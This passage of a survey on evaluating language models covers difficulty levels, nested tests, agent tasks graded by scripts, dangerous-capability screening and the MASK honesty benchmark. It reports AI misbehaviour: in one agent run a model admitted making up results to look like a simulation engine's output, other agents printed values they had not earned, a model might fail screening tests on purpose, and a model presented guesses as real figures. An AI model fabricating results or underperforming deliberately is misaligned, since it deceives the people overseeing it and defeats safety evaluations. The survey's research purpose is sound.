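*The Shared Word* (2026) compared models with three human judgments on each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right, so roughly the same puzzles were hard for it and for people. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single reason.

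Models can also fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", which more than 80% of people found in word puzzles but models missed more than 92% of the time. The models knew these words, but all three repeat a letter, which may partly explain the misses.

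On some topics, questions meant to be easier may be about as hard for models as the rest. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers and a set of models answered trivia questions from beginner to expert level. On the six topics that models found hardest, people's scores fell gradually with difficulty, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. This is partly because the topics were chosen for low model scores, which left little room for scores to fall further.

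Asking a model to put the levels in order is a poor solution. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models predict how hard exam questions were for real students. The average correlation with the students' results was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-5 reached 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44. Difficulty calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' results even less closely.

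Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. This doesn't weaken a dependency that follows from the definition or wording of the tasks. For example, a question about what supports the top box presupposes finding the top box, however hard that step is. The difference matters when a dependency is based only on which questions people find harder, or when a test stops after a model fails an "easy" level. The warning signs are that models score higher on a later level than on an earlier one, or that different models score lowest on different levels.

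In such cases, the tester can change surface details within one level instead. After "Add 3913 and 92", the next questions could be "What is 92 more than 3913?" and "Add 5924 and 83", which also needs two carries. A model that gets all the versions right can probably do tasks at that level, and the tester doesn't need to assume anything about the other levels.

### Rating questions by what they demand

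In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced the single difficulty score with 18 scales, each from 0 to 5, for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each step up is meant to represent a tenfold rise in the number of people a tester would have to ask to be fairly sure of getting one right answer. GPT-4o rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the answers of 15 models.

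A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Success fell as demand rose. Microsoft's page on the method, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on tests with high ones.

The fitted curves alone can't prove this, because the fitting method assumes that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20. But the answers show the same trend, with a negative correlation between demand and success on every scale except spatial reasoning, which few of the benchmark questions tested.

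The separate scales also predicted success better than one overall rating did. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong, so random predictions would score 0.5. The full set of scales scored 0.838, compared with 0.729 for GPT-4o's single rating of each question's difficulty. In the harder of two tests on unfamiliar material, the gap was smaller, with 0.747 for the scales and 0.699 for the single rating. Microsoft reports on its page that the method predicts GPT-4o's performance with about 88% accuracy, but this figure matches the AUROC for GPT-4o, which isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

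The two *Nature* papers conflict less than they seem to. Both find that success falls, on average, as questions get harder. The 2024 paper also finds that models can't be relied on to answer easy questions correctly, and the 2026 results are consistent with this. Some of the fitted curves start well below 100% success even at zero demand, and a model with an ability of 4 still fails half the questions at level 4.

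Using several scales also helps explain how a model can solve a hard question and fail an easy one. In a simplified formula from the 2026 paper, a model with ability *a* meets a demand *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). Suppose a model's ability is 5 in mathematics and 2 in spatial reasoning, and each question makes only one demand. The model has a 73% chance of solving a level 4 mathematics question but only a 27% chance of solving a level 3 spatial question. On a single scale of difficulty, it would appear to do better on the harder question.

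A tester who wants to find where a model starts to fail can use separate questions that increase one demand at a time. As with any difficulty tiers, the results can't show whether the model could do the easier steps that a particular right answer depends on.

### Long agent tasks graded by scripts

When AI agents do long tasks such as analysing data or pricing a financial option, a script usually grades the files they produce. These scripts often contain gates that reduce the whole score to zero if the agent fails them. Some gates have little to do with the agent's ability, even though they can look like the lower levels of a nested test.

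*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sedigin, Kovvuri and colleagues, 2026) audited five models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The scripts contained 1,078 gates, about ten per task. The researchers used a model to sort them into three kinds.

| Gate | What a failure means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The work is defective | A value is wrong or a required file is missing |
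| Process | The agent broke a rule about method | Its script didn't run the required simulation program |
| Administrative | The packaging is faulty | A file lacks a label that the grading script expects |

If the instructions state the file format, a format error counts as critical because the agent failed to do what the task asked. An administrative gate, by contrast, enforces a requirement that the agent never received. For instance, an agent might save the right values in "result.csv" when the script looks for "results.csv", a name the instructions never gave. Rerunning the script can't expose the problem because the score would be zero again.

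The researchers would mark a zero for upgrading only if an administrative gate had caused it, the instructions hadn't specified the format, the values were right and the agent hadn't falsely claimed success. No zero qualified for any of the five models, because the values were wrong in every candidate. The same was true of three newer models. Correcting for packaging therefore changed no scores on this benchmark. Administrative gates may do more harm on benchmarks where agents produce correct work more often.

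Rerunning the grading scripts on the saved files changed 8 of the five models' roughly 215 recorded failures to passes, and 36 of their 102 recorded passes to failures. Most of the clear errors had therefore favoured the agents.

A process gate can reject a correct result because the agent didn't use the required program. But it can also protect against faked work. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 admitted that it couldn't run the required engine and had made up results to resemble the engine's output. A process gate is reasonable if the method is part of what the test measures and the instructions say so.

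A builder can find administrative gates before testing any agent by taking a correct solution and changing only its packaging, such as the file name or column order. If the score drops to zero and the instructions didn't specify that detail, the builder should remove the gate or add the requirement to the instructions.

Partial credit suits these tasks better than a long series of gates. The researchers could regrade 485 runs, of which 167 (34%) had received partial scores. All-or-nothing scoring would have given those runs the same score as runs in which the agent achieved nothing.

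The tester can also inspect how the agent got its answer. Sedigin and colleagues traced the values in each answer to commands the agent had run, files it had read or text it had typed. They judged that the agent hadn't earned the result in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test the method, they inserted correct answers into runs they had cleared. They caught 36 of 38 when the answer had no source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written it. This kind of inspection therefore usually misses an agent that prints an invented value from a program.

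### When nesting costs too much

A nested test needs several questions for each target, as the published benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN-Bench | 100 pairs of videos | 1,200 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 800 videos | 3,200 |
| Spatial-IQ, free-text questions | 3,000 views of stacked objects | 27,000 |
| CADET | 10 target tasks | More than 33,000 |

The labour depends mainly on whether a person or a program writes the questions. If a person takes half an hour to write and check each question, 800 groups of four take 1,600 hours, while the 800 target questions alone take 400. A program can generate pictures of boxes and their answer keys with little labour, but collecting human answers still takes time. Having a person answer each of the 27,000 Spatial-IQ questions once, at 20 seconds per question, would take 150 hours.

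Nesting also makes scores less precise. A score of 50% on 3,200 unrelated questions has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the same number of questions is split into 800 groups, and a group counts as correct only when every answer in it is correct, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Having a model write the sub-questions saves labour, but the tester may have to drop many items, as IBM's researchers did with hard mathematics problems.

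It takes less work to ask all the target questions first, then write sub-questions for a random sample of 100 that the model got right, since a violation requires a correct target answer. If the model fails a prerequisite on 20 of them, the estimated violation rate is 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points. The tester should also write sub-questions for a smaller sample of items the model got wrong, to see whether it fails the prerequisites more often there.

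If even that takes too much work, a minimal pair needs only two questions, and a program can often change names and numbers with almost no effort. Demand ratings need no new questions, and testers can reuse them for every new model. Zhou and colleagues cut their collection to 6,179 questions by removing near-duplicates, and the models' ability profiles stayed similar.

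## Failures that remain after a model passes every level

When a model answers the target task and every prerequisite correctly, the tester can rule out shortcuts that solve the target but not the sub-tasks. But a cue that helps at every level produces no violations, however many items the test has.

Suppose the program that drew the stack of seven boxes also saved the layout as text in the picture file, and the model can read it. The model will correctly report the columns, the visible boxes, the hidden box and the total without using the picture. A model can also pass every level by memorising the answers. Rim and colleagues have published their benchmark pictures with the correct counts, so later models may have been trained on the answers to whole groups of questions.

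A bias towards one answer can also help a model at every level. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that six models were much better at spotting mistakes in definitions than at recognising correct definitions, and attributed this to a bias towards rejection. If every level of a nested test showed the model a faulty statement and asked whether it was true, a model could get full marks by always answering no. Each level therefore needs some questions where the right answer is yes and some where it is no.

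Running the test without the picture can expose a shared cue, but only if the tester scores whole groups of questions as well as single levels. Suppose a model without the picture gets 30% of the questions right at each of four levels. It will get all four right on about 0.8% of items if its correct answers are unrelated guesses, but on 30% if one cue gives away all four answers.

### Sound and subtitles in Video-MME-v2

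*Video-MME-v2* shows that one source of information can help at all levels. Sound raised Gemini-3-Pro's score at all three levels, most at level 1 (from 43.2 to 64.0). Subtitles did the same for GPT-5's group scores.

| GPT-5 | With subtitles | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 44.5 | 32.2 |
| Level 2 | 39.1 | 28.6 |
| Level 3 | 31.1 | 21.3 |
| Coherence groups | 36.3 | 23.2 |

Sound and subtitles are legitimate evidence in this benchmark, because using the soundtrack is part of understanding a video. Four of the seven kinds of level 1 question involve sound, for example by asking what is on screen when a particular noise occurs.

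Passing every level does not prove that a model can *see* what happens. If the characters in the film about Viktor mention the empty boat, the missing clothes, the insurance money and his escape, a model could answer all four questions from the subtitles. It would have followed the story, but the tester would not know whether it could notice the clothes in the boat.

First-error truncation doesn't remove this effect. Without subtitles, GPT-5's score fell by 36% on the coherence groups and by 25% on the consistency groups. The benchmark team removed questions that Gemini-3-Pro could answer in a text-only mode, which should limit the problem. But the published scores don't include a run with subtitles and no pictures, which would show how many complete chains a model can answer from the text alone.

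### Training on the levels

A model can also be trained on the sub-tasks. Rim and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-reading model, on pictures from their box-counting program. They trained some versions to give only the total, and others to write out the columns, layers, clusters, visible objects and hidden objects before adding up. They then trained the second kind further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded using the right answer format and getting close to the correct total, but not the intermediate steps.

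| Model and training | Total right | Visible count right | Hidden count right | Integrity, top-layer chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, totals only | 39.7% | 29.2% | 0.0% | Undefined |
| 7B, steps | 40.8% | 41.9% | 76.7% | 97.8% |
| 32B, untrained | 2.9% | 1.9% | 50.4% | 38.8% |
| 32B, totals only | 40.1% | 30.9% | 0.0% | Undefined |
| 32B, steps | 46.7% | 48.9% | 79.2% | 99.2% |
| 32B, steps and reinforcement | 62.6% | 64.5% | 78.2% | 99.3% |

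"7B" and "32B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Integrity is undefined for the models trained on totals because they never correctly answered the higher questions in the chain.

The 32B model trained on totals answered 88% of the sub-task questions by repeating the total. This explains how it could score zero on hidden objects, even though always answering "none" would have scored about 50%. It also explains why the model did better on the visible count, which equals the total when nothing is hidden.

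Under a gate, this model would get no credit for its totals. But its sub-task answers don't prove that it ignores hidden objects, because it had learned to answer every question with a total. Rim and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch as a fact about the model's responses, not as evidence of what it computes.

After reinforcement learning, the 32B model scored higher than people on integrity in all three chains. But the researchers took its sub-task answers from a single response, where each line could draw on the lines before it, while people and the untrained models had answered each question separately. The high integrity shows that the model's written steps agree with each other, but it might do worse if asked the same questions in separate prompts.

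Integrity can be a poor indicator of the target ability. The two 7B models got almost the same share of totals right, yet one had an integrity of 97.8% and the other got none of the higher questions in the chain right. Although learning the steps greatly changed what the 7B model could report, it barely affected how well the model counted. At 32B, learning the steps improved counting by 6.6 points.

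Reinforcement mainly made the larger model more likely to give a right answer that it could already produce. On a separate set of pictures, the researchers sampled ten answers per picture. The share of pictures with at least one right answer rose only from 88.8% to 89.9%, while the share with a right first answer rose from 36.5% to 54.3%. On the main benchmark, when the trained model got both the visible and hidden counts wrong, its total was still right about 40% of the time because the errors cancelled.

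In another experiment, Rim and colleagues trained a 7B model on all the steps but replaced the total with a placeholder. Adding up the counts in the model's final line gave the right total on 25.6% of pictures, compared with 29.2% for a model that had also learned the totals and 5.3% for the untrained model. So the steps contain enough information to recover many totals. However, nearly half the training pictures had no hidden objects, so their visible count was already the total.

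Performance on unfamiliar material is better evidence of ability. The researchers trained only on textured cubes, and the best 32B model got 66% of totals right on cubes and 56–60% on three other kinds of object. On photographs of 50 structures made of real cardboard boxes, the 7B model got 4% right before training, 24% after training on totals, 28% after training on the steps and 38% after reinforcement learning. The gap between 24% and 28% is only two photographs, but all the trained versions learned something that applied to real boxes.

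A tester who suspects that a model has trained on the sub-tasks can write new ones about the same pictures. For the stack of seven boxes, the tester could ask how many boxes would remain visible if someone removed the top one. A model that has only learned to fill in the usual list of counts may get this wrong.

### Potemkin understanding

A teacher can use a few questions to judge whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Models may misunderstand them in other ways.

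Suppose people make only two mistakes about prime numbers. Some think every odd number is prime, and others understand the rule but include 1. The table shows which numbers each group would call prime, and the answers of an imaginary model.

| | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who thinks all odd numbers are prime | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who includes 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
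| Model | No | Yes | No | No |

A teacher could identify every student who understands primes by asking only whether 1 is prime, because both kinds of mistaken student get that question wrong. The model answers it correctly but still classifies 7 as not prime.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation *f*\*. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but disagrees with *f*\* somewhere else. The term refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like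 real settlements.

Keystone questions are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. Trying a nested test on competent people doesn't show that models meet this condition. Even if people who pass every level can also count boxes in new pictures, a model that passes every level may not be able to.

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of each concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

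The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then calculated a "potemkin rate" from the models' mistakes on concepts they had defined correctly.

| Use of the concept | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the researchers doubled the error rate for classification, so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the failures look more common. The post halves all three rates to undo the scaling, but according to the paper's caption, only the classification figures were scaled.

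The post's more serious objection is that the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. Students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition may not be a keystone even for humans. The researchers offer examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but these can't show how often people would fail. Some questions may also have had debatable answers. The psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had to judge which biases the posts showed.

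The results therefore show that these models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but they don't show that people would do much better. The post also presents the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and expresses doubt that people would fail 20–30% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe the best models of late 2026.

The researchers expanded the keystone set to require correct answers to several classification questions as well as the definition. A model that passed the larger set was only modestly more likely to get all ten further questions right. That is a strict standard, though, since a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

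The researchers also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was an example. It contradicted itself in about 11% of cases on average. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The two rates can differ widely for a single model, such as o3-mini, where they were about 2% and 33%.

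*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) claims more broadly that language models can explain principles perfectly but can't reliably carry them out, and attributes this to their architecture. Whatever the cause, a question that asks only for a definition is a weak prerequisite, because a model that can define "hidden box" may still be unable to find one. The tester should ask the model to apply the definition to the picture.

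### The consistency dilemma

A model's answers at different levels can agree with each other and still be wrong, so agreement alone may not justify trusting the model more. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a case where the more self-consistent models were also more prone to known mistakes.

One study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts from five benchmarks. In each of twelve kinds of test, a model first produced something with a particular property and then judged whether the result had that property. For example, a model might change "What is 3 + 5?" so that none of the listed answers was right, add the option "None of the above", and then try to solve the new question. The score measures whether the model's two answers agree, so nobody has to check whether either is correct.

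The researchers compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the mistakes linked to that concept. They also accounted for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

Models with higher self-consistency repeated more of the mistakes. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a rise of 0.1 on the consistency scale went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The result was statistically significant, but there are three reasons for caution.

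- The link appears only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not clearly the ones on which it made more mistakes (*p* = 0.66). Although the analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, the finding depends mainly on differences among ten models.
- Much of the link comes from one of the twelve tests, in which the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges whether the explanation is incomplete. Without this test, the association was much weaker.
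- In ten of the twelve tests, the consistent answer to the judging question is always "yes". A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

As with the box counts, a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. A model that always treats a symptom as harmless will agree with its own advice when it reviews it. The study doesn't show, however, that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

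### Items removed by gates

Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded items from their consistency scores when the tests didn't make sense for those items or the model had failed an earlier step. Each rate below is calculated only from the items that reached that gate.

| Reason for exclusion | Share removed |
|---|---|
| The model could not name a single concept behind the question | 15.25% |
| The model got the original multiple-choice question wrong, or grading failed | 13.00% |
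| "None of the above" would not make sense as an option | 25.17% |
| The model refused to write the requested explanation | 7.63% |

The first three gates all apply to the "None of the above" test. If each removes its share of the items left by the previous one, only about 55% of the original items remain, and the final score describes only those. Each exclusion is reasonable. For instance, if a question asks which of three books on a shelf is leftmost and the options name all three, "None of the above" can't be right.

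The gates can also distort comparisons between models, because each model may lose different items. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and two models are each self-consistent on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. The strong model answers every original question correctly, while the weak one gets only ten of the hard ones right.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
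| Easy questions kept | 50 | 50 |
| Hard questions kept | 50 | 10 |
| Consistent answers | 45 + 25 = 70 | 45 + 5 = 50 |
| Consistency score | 70% | 83% |

The weak model appears more consistent only because the gate removed most of its hard questions. An effect like this could contribute to the link between consistency and mistakes, although the gate for wrong answers removed only 13% of items in the real study. Refusals can cause a similar bias. GPT-5.2 refused to write a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise, so that item didn't count, but it would have counted for a more compliant model.

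The same problem arises when a tester reports target accuracy only on items where the model passed the prerequisites. Rim and colleagues' best trained model got the total right on 99% of the 1,704 views where its visible and hidden counts were both right, but on only about 15% of the other 1,296. The model can therefore add, but its accuracy across all 3,000 views was 62.6%.

A tester should therefore report how many items each gate removed for each model, and compare models on the items that remain for all of them. That common set probably contains too many easy items, but it is the same for every model. The tester can also calculate the range of possible scores on the full set. If 55% of items remain and a model scores 90% on them, its score on the full set is between about 50% and 95%.

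Asking a model the higher-level questions even after it fails a gate narrows this range, provided the questions still make sense. The tester can then report both the gated score and the score on all the items.

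## Using staged tests to rule out dangerous capabilities and to test honesty

In an ordinary nested test, failing an easier question casts doubt on a right answer to the harder one. Safety testers use this kind of failure to decide whether to run the harder test at all. A realistic trial of a dangerous task, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, is slow and expensive, so testers first give the model an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If the model fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous task and skip the trial.

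*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template by the model evaluation organisation METR, describes suitable tasks for ruling out a dangerous capability as ones that "seem prerequisite" to that capability and that the model can't do even after a serious effort to make it succeed. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, which rests on five premises.

1. Causing the harm requires the dangerous task.
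2. Any model that can do the dangerous task can do the easier one.
3. The model can't do the easier task.
4. No person or tool will do the easier task for the model.
5. The other premises will stay true while people are using the model.

Errors have different consequences here than in an ordinary nested test.

| Error | Ordinary nested test | Screening test |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses the easier answer | The tester may miss a violation | The tester runs an unnecessary trial |
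| The model slips on the easier task | The model loses credit it deserved | The tester skips a trial that was needed |
| The dangerous task doesn't need the easier one | The model loses credit it deserved | The tester may declare a dangerous model safe |

A screening test should therefore be easy to pass. METR's template leaves the pass marks blank but advises setting them well below human experts' scores.

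### Testing the premises

The claim that the harm requires the dangerous task is only as reliable as the testers' search for possible routes to that harm. *Safety Cases* assigns this search to a red team, a group that looks for ways to misuse the model, and requires the team to be about as good at finding them as the model's users and the model itself.

The link between the two tasks is hard to check with data. The chance that a dangerous model fails the screen is 1 minus relation integrity, calculated over models instead of items. Testers can estimate this chance only if they have models that can do the dangerous task and run the costly trial on some models that failed the screen. If they always skip the trial after a failure, they will never find a dangerous model that the screen missed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes periodic "deeper dives" to validate its automated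 tests. These can catch such misses only if they include models that scored below the threshold.

A failed attempt also doesn't prove that the model can't do the easier task. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but a user who tries 50 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. After ten independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Safety training can also make a model refuse a task that it could do, so developers often test a version that rarely or never refuses. In its template, METR suggests fine-tuning the model on the task and giving it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may get from the model later. A model could also fail a lower level on purpose.

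A finding that models can't do a task can quickly become outdated. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, succeeded 73% of the time. METR's template calls for repeating the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a new model is trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one evaluated.

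The remaining premise is that nobody will help the model past the easier task, and a single end-to-end test checks this premise less well than the others.

### Biology screens before expert trials

OpenAI's framework applies the argument in stages, starting with automated tests that each have an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. If a model stays below the thresholds, OpenAI's safety advisory group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise, the group can ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models were below the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

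The screens in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) no longer rule out the lower of the company's two levels of biological risk, at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. At the higher level, a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The table shows the three automated screens for the lower level, followed by the biology experts' ratings.

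| Test | Threshold or scale | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Experts' rating of the model's help | 0 to 4, where 4 matches a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

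If each screen tested a true prerequisite, failing the DNA screen would have ruled out the lower level. But Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model may have reached that level, and it applied the matching safeguards. The DNA screen's automatic grading may reject valid designs and accept ones that would not work, and the company plans to drop the test.

Passing the other screens doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions about virology is only part of the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it will help a beginner. Trials with people are therefore still needed after a model passes the screens.

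Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher level, largely because of weaknesses seen in human-run tests, including poor strategic judgment and few new ideas. Unlike the automated screens, this judgment doesn't rest on a single numerical pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the lack of a pass mark in the card for the next model. The card reports that no plan produced in a trial scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he asks what score would have triggered the threshold. He agrees that the model hasn't crossed it, but if testers don't fix a number in advance, they can keep raising the threshold as models improve.

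Question-based screening tests now save little work when evaluating the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 and found that it beat every human expert's score on the fixed questions. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would lose their central role as capabilities grew, so developers would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm.

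Developers still skip some tests, but they do so by comparing whole models, not because a model has failed a prerequisite. Anthropic says it may omit trials with people for models that don't advance the frontier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card, for a biology model built on GPT-5.5, leaves out results on capabilities outside biology because they are comparable to those of the parent model. This saves effort, but the conclusion then depends on the two models being alike in the relevant skill.

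### Cyber exercises scored by steps

The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with simulated networks called ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 (next best) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
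| Full completions | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

Counting steps gives partial credit, but the average combines very different attempts. Mythos Preview's three full completions account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. A tester should report where each attempt stopped as well as the average.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser score for the same range that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. This score is less sensitive to how finely the designer divided the work. In a count of steps, a stage split into ten steps counts ten times as much as a stage described in one. However, under the milestone score, an attempt that stops just short of a milestone gets no credit for the steps completed since the previous milestone.

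As with truncated scores, occasional slips greatly lower the step count in a long chain. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete, on average, fewer than nine of the 32 steps before its first failure, so a fairly reliable model can still have a low step count.

The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a failure with a smaller budget would have been weak evidence of inability.

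The ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The missing defences are useful in a screening test, because a model that lacks the skills to take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one.

### What a closed gate conceals

Mythos Preview failed to complete another of the institute's ranges, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before those systems, so, as the institute points out, the result doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking operational technology.

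The early section blocked progress to the later ones. A model may have all the later skills and still stop at one early obstacle that a person, a tool or a newer version of the model would remove. Suppose two models attempt an attack with three stages. The percentages are each model's chance of completing a stage after reaching it.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole attack | Whole attack if somebody else completes stage 1 |
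|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 80% | 90% | 3.6% | 72% |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3.6% | 9% |

An end-to-end test can't distinguish these models, although model A is far more dangerous when used by someone who can do the first stage. Running more full attempts is an inefficient way to find the difference, because model A would reach stage 3 in only about four of every 100.

A better method is to start some attempts at each stage, with the earlier work already done. Twenty attempts from the start of stage 3 would give 20 observations of that stage. Testers can also let the model begin normally and help it past a step only when it gets stuck. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of hacking contests, used an early form of this help, giving the model a series of sub-tasks that led towards the solution.

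Other designs test the stages separately, so testers can assess every stage even if the model fails one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes tasks that involve finding a software flaw from tasks that involve exploiting one, so a model that can't find flaws can still be tested on whether it could use one that somebody else found. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from SecureBio describes aiming for each evaluation to measure one specific capability.

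Testing the stages separately doesn't measure the difficulty of connecting them, though. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which test skills in isolation, but finished only three of ten attempts at the 32-step attack. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives a fair estimate for the whole attack only if a model does as well from a prepared starting point as from one it reached itself. A prepared start may include facts the model would have overlooked, or leave out something it would have learned on the way. Testers should report assisted and unassisted results separately, as with any supplied prerequisite.

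The person using the model can also do a step that the model fails. In Anthropic's trials, Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as real figures. People who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The same model could therefore fail with a beginner and succeed with a specialist. Whoever makes an inability argument should state what kind of user it covers, and the tester should supply the steps that such a user could do without the model.

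### Eliciting a belief before testing honesty

Honesty tests also need an easier question before the harder one. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so the tester has to find out what the model believes before judging what it says. The model doesn't have to answer this first question correctly, as it would an ordinary prerequisite, because the tester compares its later statement with its belief.

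In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends somebody to accept as true. Their three-step test uses 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example contains a factual proposition, the true answer, a neutral question about the fact and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false.

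1. The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and, separately, ask the neutral question three times. If the proposition has only two possible answers, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
2. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer each one commits to, if any.
3. A program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

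One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The rate was 11.4%, so the proposition is true. The table shows how the benchmark would classify some possible results.

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |
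| Above 5% | No clear answer | Evasion, not counted as a lie |
| Answers vary | Not above 5% | No belief, not counted as a lie |

Repeating the neutral question keeps most random guesses from looking like beliefs. On a proposition with two answers, a model that guesses at random gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. Requiring five consistent answers lowers this to about 6%.

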